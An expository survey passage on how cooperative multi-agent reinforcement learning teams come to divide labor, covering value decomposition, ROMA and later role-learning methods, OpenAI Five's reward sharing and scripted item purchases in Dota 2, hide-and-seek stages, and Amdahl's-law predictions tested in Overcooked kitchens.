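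Partial sharing is a compromise between one shared network and separate networks. Selective parameter sharing, for example, groups similar agents during pre-training and then gives each group its own network. Tessera and colleagues tested it in a game where each of thirty agents must find the landmark of its own color without seeing any agent's color, including its own. With five colors and six agents per color, the labeled shared network scored −835, separate networks −403 and selective sharing −422, where scores nearer 0 are better. With three colors, the scores were −430, −415 and −407, in the same order. Apparently the labeled network could not handle five kinds of behavior, though it could handle three.

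### Credit assignment and lazy agents

In the two-task game, an agent can find its slope by trying both tasks a few times, but in longer tasks, each agent's contribution is much harder to infer from the team reward.

Suppose two cooks share a reward, and one has already learned to serve soup. If the other is standing still when a delivery earns them both points, the update makes standing still more likely. Sunehag and colleagues call such rewards spurious and trace the lazy agent problem to partial observability, since an agent often can't see what earned the points. Over many episodes, the spurious rewards should roughly cancel out, because they also follow when the second cook walks about. But a beginner who tries to help also gets in the way, which reduces the team's reward. Because its partner already scores, the second cook learns to do nothing, which also breaks the symmetry between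 the learners but leaves one cook with all the work.

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is *value decomposition*. A *Q-value* is an estimate of the future reward that follows from an action. Their method gives each agent its own Q-value and trains the sum to predict the team's reward:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = Q_1(o_1,a_1) + Q_2(o_2,a_2),$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $a_i$ is its action. If the team earns more whenever the second cook fetches a dish, the sum can match the reward only if $Q_2$ is higher for fetching than for standing still. After training, each agent simply takes the action with its own highest Q-value. The method outperformed training on the undivided team reward, especially in combination with weight sharing, role information and communication channels between the agents.

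Value decomposition has difficulty when agents must choose different roles. If the team's value is the sum of the agents' Q-values, the two-task game requires $Q_1(A)+Q_2(B)=1$ and $Q_1(B)+Q_2(A)=1$, which add up to 2. It also requires $Q_1(A)+Q_2(A)=0$ and $Q_1(B)+Q_2(B)=0$, which add up to 0. Both totals contain the same four numbers, so no set of Q-values fits. Fu and colleagues prove that the problem affects every decomposition in which the agents can find all the best joint actions by each choosing its own best action. They tried three such methods on the game, and none could fit the rewards. A team could still end up with one of the two good assignments, but its estimates of the game's rewards would be wrong.

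### ROMA

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first deep-learning method designed to encourage roles. In earlier role-based systems, designers defined the roles. ROMA is now mainly of historical interest, but many later methods build on its idea of a learned role variable.

At every step, a network called the role encoder turns agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ into a bell-shaped probability distribution over points in a three-dimensional space. The agent's role $\rho_i$ is a random draw from it:

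$$\rho_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i,\sigma_i), \qquad (\mu_i,\sigma_i)=f(o_i).$$

A second network, the decoder, turns $\rho_i$ into the weights of the agent's policy, which makes the decoder a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs another network's weights. All agents use the same encoder and decoder, so those with nearby roles act alike and learn from one another's experience, while those with distant roles can act differently. Two agents with identical observations get the same role distribution, so only the random draw can give them different roles.

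Nothing so far makes the roles meaningful, so Wang and colleagues added two terms to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The first ties an agent's role to its behavior over time:

$$\mathcal{L}_I=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\rho_i\mid o_i)\,\|\,q(\rho_i\mid\tau_i,o_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the agent's history of observations and actions, $q$ is a network that predicts the role from that history, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The term is small when $q$ predicts the role well. It discourages roles that change with every new observation.

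The other term compares agents with one another:

$$\mathcal{L}_D=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|D\|_F-\sum_{i\neq j}\min\{q(\rho_i\mid\tau_j,o_j)+d(\tau_i,\tau_j),\,U\}\Big].$$

$q(\rho_i\mid\tau_j,o_j)$ is high when agent $j$'s history would predict agent $i$'s role, meaning the two have similar roles. The learned function $d$ estimates how different their behavior is. A pair can lower the loss by having similar roles or by behaving differently, up to a cap $U$, which Wang and colleagues set to 1. The matrix $D$ holds the estimated differences for all pairs, and $\|D\|_F$, the square root of the sum of their squares, penalizes treating too many pairs as different. Together, these terms favor a few distinct roles, each shared by several agents.

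The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{TD}+\lambda_I\mathcal{L}_I+\lambda_D\mathcal{L}_D,$$

with $\lambda_I=10^{-4}$ and $\lambda_D=10^{-2}$ in all experiments. $\mathcal{L}_{TD}$ is the usual error in predicting the team's reward. To combine the agents' Q-values, ROMA uses QMIX, a form of value decomposition that replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one of the Q-values rises.

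Wang and colleagues tested ROMA on six standard SMAC maps and three new ones, with five training runs each. ROMA won more often than QMIX and four other methods. A version of QMIX with about as many weights as ROMA still did worse, so ROMA's lead did not come from size alone. QMIX with separate networks learned more slowly than ordinary QMIX, which illustrates that separate networks need more data. On the three maps where the researchers removed parts of the method, $\mathcal{L}_D$ mattered more than $\mathcal{L}_I$. Without either term, ROMA did worse than QMIX on two of those maps.

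Some roles match differences already built into the game. On one map, the team has a Medivac, which can heal, and two kinds of soldier. The Medivac's role had separated from the others after 6 million training steps, and the two kinds of soldier separated later. The learned difference score was about 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type. Learning these differences is useful, but it explains little about how identical agents come to differ.

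A map on which ten identical marines fight eleven is a better test of ROMA. At the start of one battle, the roles depended on where each marine stood, which helped the team form an arc around the enemy. A few steps later, they depended on health, and the healthiest marines moved forward to draw fire while wounded ones shot from farther back. A marine that lost health would lose its role, so ROMA's "roles" describe a division of labor that changes within the battle rather than role specialization.

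### Later role-learning methods

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, linked behavior to the agent's identity. They added a reward for the *mutual information* between an agent's identity and its trajectory $\tau$, meaning everything it observes and does:

$$I(\tau;\mathrm{id})=H(\tau)-H(\tau\mid\mathrm{id}).$$

$H$ measures unpredictability. The value is high when the team as a whole does many different things but each agent is predictable once we know its identity. This comes closer to role specialization, since an agent's identity does not change between episodes.

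To limit the extra data needed, Li and colleagues split each agent's Q-value into a part shared by the whole team and an individual part, and penalized large individual parts. In a small maze game, four agents relied more on their individual parts to reach different rooms and more on the shared part to collect dots once inside. The method beat its competitors in three football scenarios and on four very difficult SMAC maps, but only tied with them on two easier ones. In a hard football scenario, the method lost much of its lead when the penalty was removed, so too much diversity hurt the team. Without individual parts, it did worse than one of the ordinary methods. However, it performed worse in later tests than ordinary training with shared or separate networks, which is partly why Tessera and colleagues left it out of their comparisons.

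Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, applied learned roles to social dilemmas, where each agent starts with its own reward. Each agent learns how much of its reward to give to each of the others, and those shares serve as its role variable. The paper reports a stable division of labor, but its agents had to learn to share rewards that a cooperative team shares from the start.

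Tessera and colleagues dropped the extra rewards. In HyperMARL, a hypernetwork takes only an agent's label and outputs the weights of the network that processes that agent's observations. Because the label and the observation enter separately, training averages each agent's experience before updating the shared hypernetwork, which reduces conflict between agents. When four agents had to collect four different pieces of food, HyperMARL matched separate networks, while the labeled shared network did worse even with twice the training. HyperMARL also beat the labeled shared network when seventeen agents each controlled one part of a simulated humanoid body. In the game with five colors, it scored −418, about the same as separate networks.

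HyperMARL needs more weights than separate networks when the team is small, but the number hardly grows as agents are added. The food and navigation tests are good evidence that one shared system can hold several roles, but they gave each agent its own reward, so they do not show that a team reward would produce those roles.

*R3DM* (Goel, Omama and colleagues, 2025) returned to role variables and the problem of agents that start out identical. A method such as ROMA gives similar roles to two firefighting drones with similar observations, so both may fly to the same fire. R3DM also rewards roles that lead to different futures. It trains one model to predict an agent's next observation from its history and action, and a second model that also takes the agent's role as input. The agent gets extra reward when including its role improves the prediction. Another bonus encourages agents to favor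 different actions in different roles.

R3DM raised win rates by up to 20 percent over earlier methods in StarCraft battles. On two of the randomized SMACv2 maps with five units a side, it won about as often as ACORM, the role method it extends. Its lead was small in battles of ten against eleven, where every method performed poorly. Designers must set the number of roles in advance. On one map, Goel and colleagues tried between two and eight roles and found no significant difference in final performance, although three roles gave the fastest learning. The method probably hasn't found a fixed set of jobs that the battle requires, since two roles did about as well as eight.

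### Comparisons with ordinary training

Amir and colleagues object that methods for promoting diversity rest on the assumption that diversity helps with the task. If a task doesn't reward different behavior, the terms these methods add can only distract learners from the team's reward. Researchers tested most of these methods on StarCraft battles, which may not reward different behavior.

Ordinary policy-gradient training was a strong competitor to role-based methods on SMAC. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared MAPPO, a team version of a common policy-gradient method, with RODE, a successor to ROMA that restricts each role to a subset of the actions. MAPPO has no role variable and normally uses one network for all agents. With the same amount of training data, it matched or beat RODE on 10 of 14 SMAC maps. With more data, it matched or beat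 RODE's results on nearly all of them. Goel and colleagues did not include MAPPO in their tests, so R3DM's gains are over other value-based methods.

HyperMARL also gained little in this kind of task, reaching win rates similar to those of the shared networks in a faster reimplementation of the StarCraft battles. Tessera and colleagues left ROMA and RODE out of their comparisons because earlier studies had found that the two methods had only limited practical advantages.

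Better credit assignment can raise win rates without any role variable. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method won 87 percent of games with five marines against six, compared with 75 percent for MAPPO and 78 percent for a variant in which each agent learns independently. With 25 marines on each side, all three won more than 99 percent. A gain over an older method on these maps is therefore weak evidence that the team needed roles.

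Full sharing is not always best, though. Fu and colleagues found that policies specific to each agent improved on standard policy-gradient training in many StarCraft and football scenarios. When a role method performs only as well as a shared network, the shared network may have learned to divide the work too, for example by sending healthy marines forward and wounded ones back.

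## Observed roles in OpenAI Five and hide-and-seek

ROMA and its successors add terms to the training objective to encourage roles. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained agents to play Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) and hide-and-seek on a much larger scale without such terms, and observers saw a division of labor in both games. The Dota 2 heroes' different abilities could explain some of it, but the hiders in hide-and-seek are all alike, so any differences in their behavior must come from training and from their positions.

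### Supports and carries

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and streams of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps walk along them. Each player controls one hero, who earns gold mainly by landing the killing blow on a creep or an enemy hero, and spends it on items that make the hero stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes.

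Gold on the map is limited, and some heroes gain more from it than others. A *carry* is weak at first but becomes very powerful once it has expensive items. A *support* has abilities that are useful without such items, such as healing a teammate or freezing an enemy in place. Human teams therefore usually let the carry take most of the gold. The supports protect the carry, leave kills to it, and spend what little gold they have on things the whole team needs, such as *wards*, which reveal part of the map. Players call any hero with priority for gold a *core*, and number the positions from 1, for the hero that should get the most gold, to 5.

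Amir and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this kind of specialization, because it assumes that it doesn't matter which agent does which task. In Dota 2 it matters a lot, since the same 1,000 gold is worth more to a carry than to a support. Any team that learned to play well would probably treat the two kinds of hero differently, so it is more informative to examine where the trained team departed from human habits and which parts of its play came from training.

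### Five copies of one network

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019 on a slightly simplified version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes available. It played 80 percent of its games against its current self and the rest against past versions, gathering about 45,000 years of experience by OpenAI's count. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. However, OpenAI counted games that people abandoned as wins, and these made up over two fifths of the total.

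*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the design of OpenAI Five. The system used five copies of a single network with about 159 million weights. Each copy controlled one hero and had its own memory. The copies had nearly identical observations because teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map. Only a few of the roughly 16,000 observed values depended on the hero, such as its distance from other units and the ground around it. An extra input indicated which hero each copy controlled, which allowed the copies to act differently.

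The extra input was the network's own summary of the hero, calculated from data that included the hero's abilities, items and health, so it contained more information than an index number. OpenAI also picked the heroes at random for every training game, so the network had to learn to play each hero alongside many combinations of teammates. A role could therefore belong to a hero but not to one of the five copies, since the third copy, for example, might control a support in one game and a carry in the next.

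In June 2018, OpenAI (2018) wrote that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel, but the final design linked them. Each hero's copy of the network condensed its observations into a long list of numbers. For each number in the first quarter of that list, all five copies received the largest value that any of them had calculated. Berner and colleagues added this step so that a copy could respond to the few observations that only a teammate had, but they did not test whether the team needed those observations. Even without the link, the copies could have split up the work, as labeled agents can in the two-task game.

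### Team spirit

OpenAI's reward paid for much more than winning. Every hero received 5 points for a win and 2.25 for the destruction of an enemy's outermost tower. Other rewards went only to the hero responsible, including 0.006 points for each unit of gold it gained and −1 for dying. A setting called *team spirit*, $\tau$, controlled how much of this individual reward the heroes shared:

$$r_i=(1-\tau)\,\rho_i+\tau\,\bar{\rho}.$$

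Here $\rho_i$ is the reward hero $i$ earned itself, $\bar{\rho}$ is the average over the five heroes, and $r_i$ is the reward hero $i$ learned from. When team spirit is 0, each hero keeps what it earns. When it is 1, every hero gets the team average, the same fully shared reward that Radke and colleagues used.

Suppose one hero gains 250 gold and nothing else happens. Its own reward is $250\times0.006=1.5$, and the team average is $1.5/5=0.3$. With team spirit at 0.3, the hero receives $0.7\times1.5+0.3\times0.3=1.14$, and each teammate receives $0.3\times0.3=0.09$. The table shows how the split changes with team spirit. OpenAI also subtracted the opponents' average reward and scaled down rewards that came later in the game, but the table leaves out both adjustments.

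| Team spirit | Hero that takes the gold | Each teammate | Loss from leaving the gold to a teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 0.09 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The total is 1.5 in every row, but the amount a hero loses by leaving gold to a teammate, as human supports do, changes. With team spirit at 1, the hero loses nothing but also gains nothing right away. The reward favors giving the gold to the carry only because the carry can use it to win fights and destroy towers later, and the network has to learn this from those later rewards. Team spirit can therefore remove a conflict between supports and carries, but it doesn't determine who should get the gold.

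OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. (The June 2018 post gives a range from 0 to 1, but it describes an earlier version of the system.) Berner and colleagues started low to simplify credit assignment. A beginner first has to learn how to move and fight, and it learns this more easily if its reward depends mostly on its own actions.

Berner and colleagues tested team spirit, the degree to which heroes share rewards, by fixing it at different values in short training runs. They measured skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat OG scores 254. Up to about 125, the team with no sharing improved fastest. At 150 and 175, a team spirit of 0.5 gave the fastest progress. The researchers expected 1.0 to be best later in training, but the runs ended too early to show it. They measured only skill and not how the heroes divided the gold, so we can't tell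 from this test whether sharing rewards changed any hero's role.

The agents apparently did not need to share rewards fully to play very well. After the OG match, OpenAI trained a second team, called Rerun, from scratch and raised its team spirit only from 0.3 to 0.8. Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI had planned to raise team spirit to 1.0 but stopped training once Rerun had surpassed the original.

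At one stage, the developers randomly chose one of four team spirit values for each game and let the network observe it, hoping for some very selfless games and some very selfish ones. They soon decided this wasn't helping and turned it off. If they had trained a network this way for longer, they could have given it the same heroes with different levels of team spirit and seen whether the supports still gave up gold.

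### Learned and scripted parts of a role

Much of what makes a hero a support or a carry came from outside the network. The game sets each hero's abilities, and OpenAI scripted the order in which heroes improved those abilities and bought items. In matches against people, each hero always followed the same item list. During training, the script varied the list by removing some items and adding others that people usually buy for that hero. Berner and colleagues note that this was the only part of the system that used data from human games. Human ideas about roles could influence OpenAI Five through these items, because a hero can turn gold into power only by buying them. If the script buys a hero cheap items that help its teammates, collecting much gold for that hero has little benefit.

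The choice of which heroes bought wards was partly learned and partly scripted. A small additional network learned to predict, from each copy's memory, where its hero would rank in wealth within the team at the end of the game. This forecast reflected how the copies actually divided the gold. The purchasing script used it to assign wards and other shared items to the heroes expected to end up poorest, as human players traditionally do.

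The network learned where to place wards, but perhaps not for the reason a human support would have. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in April 2019, players asked why the bots sometimes placed four wards in the same spot. nadipity, one of the developers, explained that a script did the buying, so a hero might use up an item it didn't want. A colleague suggested that the heroes placed wards to free up space for more valuable items. If so, a hero that looks like a support helping its team see the map is sometimes only making room in its inventory. nadipity also said that the developers had deliberately added heroes suited to position 4, a support position, to balance the selection.

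OpenAI also intervened in where the heroes went. At one stage of training, all five tended to gather in a single lane and fight whoever came. This brought quick rewards but left the gold in the other two lanes to the opponents. OpenAI then assigned each hero at random to one or more lanes in every training game, and took away 0.15 points for each second it spent elsewhere. Before rewards were shared among teammates, ten seconds in the wrong lane lost a hero as many points as 250 gold earned. The penalty ended at a random time in each game.

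Random lane assignments forced the network to practice with the heroes spread out, though they could not have taught it which hero belongs in which lane. Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without the assignments and found little benefit, which is some evidence that the penalty was unnecessary. However, the comparison again measured skill, and they don't report whether the heroes still gathered in one lane without the penalty.

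The item scripts and the heroes' abilities could not have fully determined how OpenAI Five divided labor. Berner and colleagues mention that OpenAI Five and human players use the hero Riki in very different ways. The network chose from moment to moment where each hero went, whether it fought or collected gold, and which teammates it stayed close to. Anything original in OpenAI Five's division of labor should appear in these choices.

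### How the team shared its gold

One way OpenAI Five departed from human play, according to OpenAI's June 2018 post, was by giving supports a lot of early gold and experience. OpenAI said this made the team's strength peak earlier in the game, so it could win fights and finish quickly. The commentator William "Blitz" Lee said after playing it that the team felt like "five selfless players". But this early version played without wards, so supports had lost one of their main jobs and one of the things they spend gold on, and it probably made sense for them to fight more.

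Berner and colleagues report that as the agents improved over the following months, they began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as people do. They still moved heroes between areas of the map more often than human teams, which tend to give each hero an area and change it only occasionally. Both descriptions summarize comments by human players, and Berner and colleagues warn that the style of play is hard to analyze rigorously.

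Reports on the OG match suggest that OpenAI Five still spread its gold more evenly than a human team. According to The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019), OpenAI Five's richest and poorest heroes differed by just over 7,000 gold at the end of the first game, while OG's differed by more than 18,000. The Game Haus also noticed that OpenAI Five's supports killed enemies as fast as they could instead of leaving the final blow to a carry. We might expect this with team spirit at 1, because the immediate reward for the gold is then the same whoever takes it.

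Dotabuff's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from replays of both games. Human supports often have almost no items and little experience ten minutes into a game, but OpenAI Five had no heroes like that. Both supports and cores left their lanes to attack enemies elsewhere. After 15 to 20 minutes, the heroes better at collecting gold began to pull ahead, though never by as much as in human teams. Jesse "JerAx" Vainikka, who played support for OG, had the same impression. In LiquidDota's *Jerax Interview Post OpenAI Event*, he argued that having the cores collect gold while the supports go without is a strong habit among human players and not always right. He added that he had long believed this, so he may have been quick to see it in the bots.

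The accounts agree, but they all describe the same two games, and there are several other explanations for the more even spread.

The choice of heroes may affect how evenly a team shares its gold. Player.One's *AI Sweeps TI8 Champion OG Dota 2* lists both teams' heroes in the first game. OpenAI Five had Sniper, Gyrocopter, Crystal Maiden, Death Prophet and Sven, of which only Crystal Maiden is normally a support. OG had two usual supports, Earthshaker and Witch Doctor. A team with four cores will probably share its gold more evenly than a team with three, even if both follow the usual human rules.

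The Game Haus points out that supports also earn more gold in a team that keeps winning fights. A fairer comparison would use games in which OpenAI Five fell behind, or human teams that were winning with similar heroes. The restricted selection of heroes may also have contributed. Some readers of Dotabuff's article argued that the selection left out heroes who can hold off an early group attack alone, and that if those heroes were available, a team that shares its gold evenly would eventually lose to one with a rich carry.

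A fourth possibility is the reward. OpenAI gave 0.006 points for each unit of gold, no matter which hero gained it. With team spirit at 1, each of the five heroes received 0.0012 of those points, so early in the game a total of about 4,200 gold brought every hero as much reward as the 5 points for winning. A human team cares about gold only as far as it helps them win. OpenAI Five was rewarded directly for gold, even when a support with little use for it collected it, and this may have encouraged all five heroes to collect as much as they could. Dotabuff observed that the team had more total gold and experience than its opponents, which would fit this explanation but would also fit OpenAI Five simply being the better team.

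Berner and colleagues trained one small-scale team on nothing but wins and losses. It learned much more slowly but eventually beat a scripted opponent consistently. From watching its games, they judged that it played the opening less well than the usual version but had learned to coordinate fights toward the end. They do not mention whether it developed roles like supports and carries. This team would have been the best case to examine, since no reward for gold or kills could have shaped its roles.

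An exhibition match in August 2018 gives a rough idea of how much depends on the heroes. OpenAI (2018) reported that OpenAI Five beat a team of strong human players twice, in 22 and 25 minutes. For the third game, the audience picked OpenAI Five's heroes, choosing ones it expected to do badly. GosuGamers' *Bots decimate humans in the OpenAI exhibition match* describes the lineup as "a greedy, all-core draft", meaning that all five heroes needed the gold. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 2.9 percent at the start. The estimate rose to 17 percent at one point, but OpenAI Five lost after 36 minutes.

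The network and the human opponents were the same in all three games, so the heroes were probably the main reason for the loss. We can't conclude from one game that the team lost because it had no supports, since the audience could have chosen heroes that were weak for other reasons. But if roles had come mainly from what the network learned, we might have expected the team to cope better with five cores by having some of them act as supports.

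### The rules of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) removed the differences between teammates by giving all agents the same round body and the same actions. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with random walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab an object in front of them, and lock an object in place so that only their own team can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, agents receive no reward and the seekers cannot move, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

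After that, every hider receives 1 point at each step if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents are penalized for leaving the play area but get no reward for touching a box, moving a ramp or helping a teammate.

Under this reward, neglecting any part of the preparations hurts the hiders, because the seekers need only one way in. A hider can drag only one object at a time, and preparation time is short. Two hiders can therefore finish more than one could if they work on different objects, but they waste half their effort if they go for the same one. In Amir and colleagues' terms, the task has two of the features that favor specialists, since the team does badly if it neglects a job and an agent cannot split its effort between jobs at any given moment. The theory doesn't cover the game exactly, because a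 fast enough hider could do several jobs one after another.

In hide-and-seek, all the agents normally used the same network weights, but each acted on its own observations and memory. An agent could see only unobstructed objects and agents in front of it, and it had range sensors for its immediate surroundings. Two hiders could therefore act differently without a label to tell them apart, unlike the copies in OpenAI Five, which saw nearly the same thing.

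The shared reward also created a credit assignment problem. If one hider leaves a gap in the shelter, its teammates lose points as well, perhaps long after the mistake. During training, Baker and colleagues used a second network to estimate how much reward each agent could expect. This network had access to the whole scene, including parts the agent couldn't see. When they restricted the network to what the agent saw and trained with the same amount of computing, the agents never got past the third of the game's six stages.

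### Six stages

The hiders and seekers kept adapting to each other, and their strategies went through six stages. OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that the developers hadn't known some of these strategies were possible in their simulation.

| Stage | Who changes | What they learn to do | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both teams | Run away and give chase | Early training |
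| Fort building | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them | 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the fort | 100 million |
| Ramp defense | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| Surf defense | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the fort | Later |

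Box surfing exploits a quirk of the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it grabs the box it is standing on, the box moves with it.

Each new defense gave the hiders more to do in the same 96 steps. At first they only had to build a fort, then also deal with two ramps, and finally lock every box in the area. The advantage of dividing the work should therefore have grown during training, although the rules and the reward stayed the same.

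The six stages don't depend on teamwork. When Baker and colleagues trained with only one hider and one seeker, the agents still went through all of them, as long as the walls and starting positions varied. In a published example from the main game, a lone hider locks both ramps and then builds a fort from two boxes and a wall. A hider is therefore a generalist that can do the whole job alone or share it with teammates. It has to be able to work alone because many games in the main training had only one hider.

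### Boxes and ramps

Baker and colleagues report that the hiders "learn efficient division of labor". In their main example, hiders building a shelter often each bring their own box. At the stage when hiders try to lock everything during the preparation time, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

Larger teams locked more boxes in total but fewer per hider. Each member of a pair locked about 63 percent as many boxes as a hider working alone, and each member of a team of three locked about 45 percent as many. Part of the reason may be that the area held only three to nine boxes, so if one hider could lock most of them alone, teammates could add little. Baker and colleagues mention that teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking every box, so the limited number of boxes probably mattered most for teams of three.

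The extra boxes also don't prove that the hiders coordinated, because a team can lock more boxes just by having more hiders. Suppose there are six boxes and each hider has time to lock three, which it picks at random, ignoring its teammates. A lone hider locks 3 boxes. With two hiders, each box has a one in four chance of being left unlocked, so they lock 4.5 on average, which is 50 percent more. Three hiders lock 5.25 on average, or 75 percent more. These figures aren't a prediction, since the real game differs in many ways; for example, the hiders also have to move ramps. To find out whether the hiders coordinated, we would have to know whether they went for the same box less often than hiders that ignored one another would.

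Moving a box while a teammate moves a ramp would be a clearer case of different jobs. A World Economic Forum article (2019) reports this division, explaining that there often wasn't time for both hiders to go after the ramps, so one prepared the fort while the other was on "ramp patrol". In their account of the main game, Baker and colleagues write only that the hiders drag the ramps away and lock them, without saying which hider did what.

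The clearest hide-and-seek example with a ramp comes from a simpler version of the game. It has fixed inner walls, one corner room with one or two doors, two boxes and one ramp. The hiders block the doors with the boxes. They cannot lock the ramp in this version, so they have to bring it into the room with them. In one game, one hider fetches the ramp while the other drags a box out of a corner and passes it to its teammate. The two hiders do different work at the same time, and passing the box is useful only because the first hider is there to take it.

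A more elaborate division appeared in a variant where three hiders had to protect food from two seekers. Two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in place, the third hider quickly brought a box to wall them in, without blocking its teammates' way out. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. No one had designed these jobs or given the hiders separate rewards for them. There were only two seekers to push, so one hider was free to do something else.

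### Did any hider have a lasting role?

Neither Baker and colleagues nor OpenAI's post reports that a hider kept the same job from one game to the next, and in the usual set-up one probably could not have. The published description lists each agent's team among its observations, but no number that distinguishes one hider from another. If their memories start empty in each game, as is normal in this kind of training, hiders with the same weights are interchangeable, and whichever one started nearer to the ramp or happened to move first probably fetches it.

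A test with larger teams also makes it less likely that the hiders had learned fixed jobs. Baker and colleagues took hiders that had only played in teams of up to three and tested them in teams of four to six. The hiders' reward fell only gradually, and some drop was inevitable because every additional hider also has to stay out of sight. If the agents had learned three fixed jobs, a fourth hider would have had no job to do and might have been in the way. A rule such as "take the nearest thing that nobody is dealing with" would work as well for six hiders as for two, though the test doesn't show that they used this rule.

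Baker and colleagues also trained agents with separate weights, which made lasting roles possible. These agents reached all six stages but needed more training than agents with shared weights. One network could have specialized in moving ramps and kept that role in every game. Baker and colleagues do not say whether this happened, although they could easily have counted how often each network moved the ramps.

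### What observation can establish

A single recorded game is enough to show that agents trained on a team reward can divide labor. Such a game matters more for the hiders than for OpenAI Five, because the hiders had no scripts, labels or bodies that could have produced the division. One game doesn't show how common the behavior is. Baker and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate each strategy, and they say only that hiders "often" brought one box each.

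Watching agents also doesn't reliably show why they split up, since hiders that each go for the nearest box can look as if they are taking each other into account. One test would be to keep teammates from seeing each other during the preparation time. If they then went for the same box more often, they must have been using what they saw of each other. Another test would be to put two hiders that had trained only alone in the same game and count the boxes they lock. Any increase over a lone hider would come from having a second hider, and only a further increase in hiders trained together could be due to learning in a team.

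For OpenAI Five, the most useful change would be to the item scripts. If Crystal Maiden followed a carry's script and most of the gold still went to other heroes, her abilities or the network's learned behavior would have to explain it. If she began to collect more, the script had been responsible for part of her role. Training a network from scratch with each script would be a stronger test, because an existing network might keep behavior it had learned with the old one. OpenAI trained Rerun for a different purpose, but comparing how it and the original distributed gold among the same heroes would show whether the more even distribution was a chance result of one long training run.

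## Controlled experiments on when roles form

OpenAI wanted to find out how well its teams could play, and it seldom changed one feature of a game to see whether the division of labor changed too. Other researchers have run smaller experiments of this kind, varying the number of pots in a kitchen, the number of agents sharing a reward, or the ground that robots have to cross, and then training or evolving new teams.

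### When two cooks can work side by side

Two generalists save time only if they can do the same work at the same time. Mieczkowski and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction using Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about computing. Splitting a program among processors speeds up only the parts that can run at the same time. The other parts take as long as before, so each extra processor helps less than the last.

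To apply the rule to a team, divide the task into steps, and let $f(i)$ be the share of its time that a lone agent spends on step $i$. The shares add up to 1. If a second agent makes step $i$ go $s(i)$ times as fast, that step now takes $f(i)/s(i)$, and the whole task takes the sum of these times. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_i f(i)/s(i)}.$$

Mieczkowski and colleagues call $S$ the task's *parallelizability*. The factor $s(i)$ depends on $B_i$, the number of agents that can do step $i$ at once. For the $N$th agent to join, it is

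$$s(i)=\frac{\min(N,B_i)}{\min(N-1,B_i)}.$$

If two cooks have one pot, $s(i)$ is 1 for the steps that need the pot, so the second cook doesn't speed them up. With two pots, $s(i)$ is 2 for those steps.

Suppose a lone cook spends half its time at a pot that only one cook can use, and the other half on work that two cooks can do at once. Then $S = 1/(0.5/1+0.5/2) \approx 1.33$. With a second pot, $S = 1/(0.5/2+0.5/2) = 2$, and two generalists make twice as much soup as one. Low values of $S$ predict specialists, because a second generalist would spend much of its time waiting and should take over a different part of the work instead.

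The formula doesn't account for generalists taking turns. Suppose a lone cook makes one soup a minute, spending half that time at the pot. If two cooks share one pot, with one using it while the other does the rest, and they swap every half minute, they make two soups a minute. Two specialists, one of them always at the pot, also make two. Amdahl's law excludes this kind of turn-taking because it treats each step as ending before the next begins, and Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves it out. Specialists would be faster in this kitchen only if swapping places took time, as in Adam Smith's argument, but the formula includes no switching time.

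### 3,200 kitchens

In their first experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues generated 3,200 Overcooked kitchens from 14 floor plans and five recipes, varying the number and positions of workstations. They estimated $f(i)$ from the walking distance for each step, and crowding from how many of the shortest routes through the kitchen use the same stretch of floor.

In each kitchen, the researchers trained two separate networks together, starting over five times, and kept the pair that earned the most. The reward was not purely shared during the first quarter of training, because each cook also earned a gradually shrinking bonus for useful steps such as putting an onion in the pot.

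Of the best pairs, 74.9 percent were specialized, meaning they had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.5. Almost half of all pairs scored above 0.9 and so hardly overlapped, while 22.3 percent scored below 0.1. The correlation between $S$ and the divergence was −0.49, so cooks tended to specialize less where they could work side by side, but there were many exceptions. For three of the 14 floor plans, the correlation was too weak to rule out chance.

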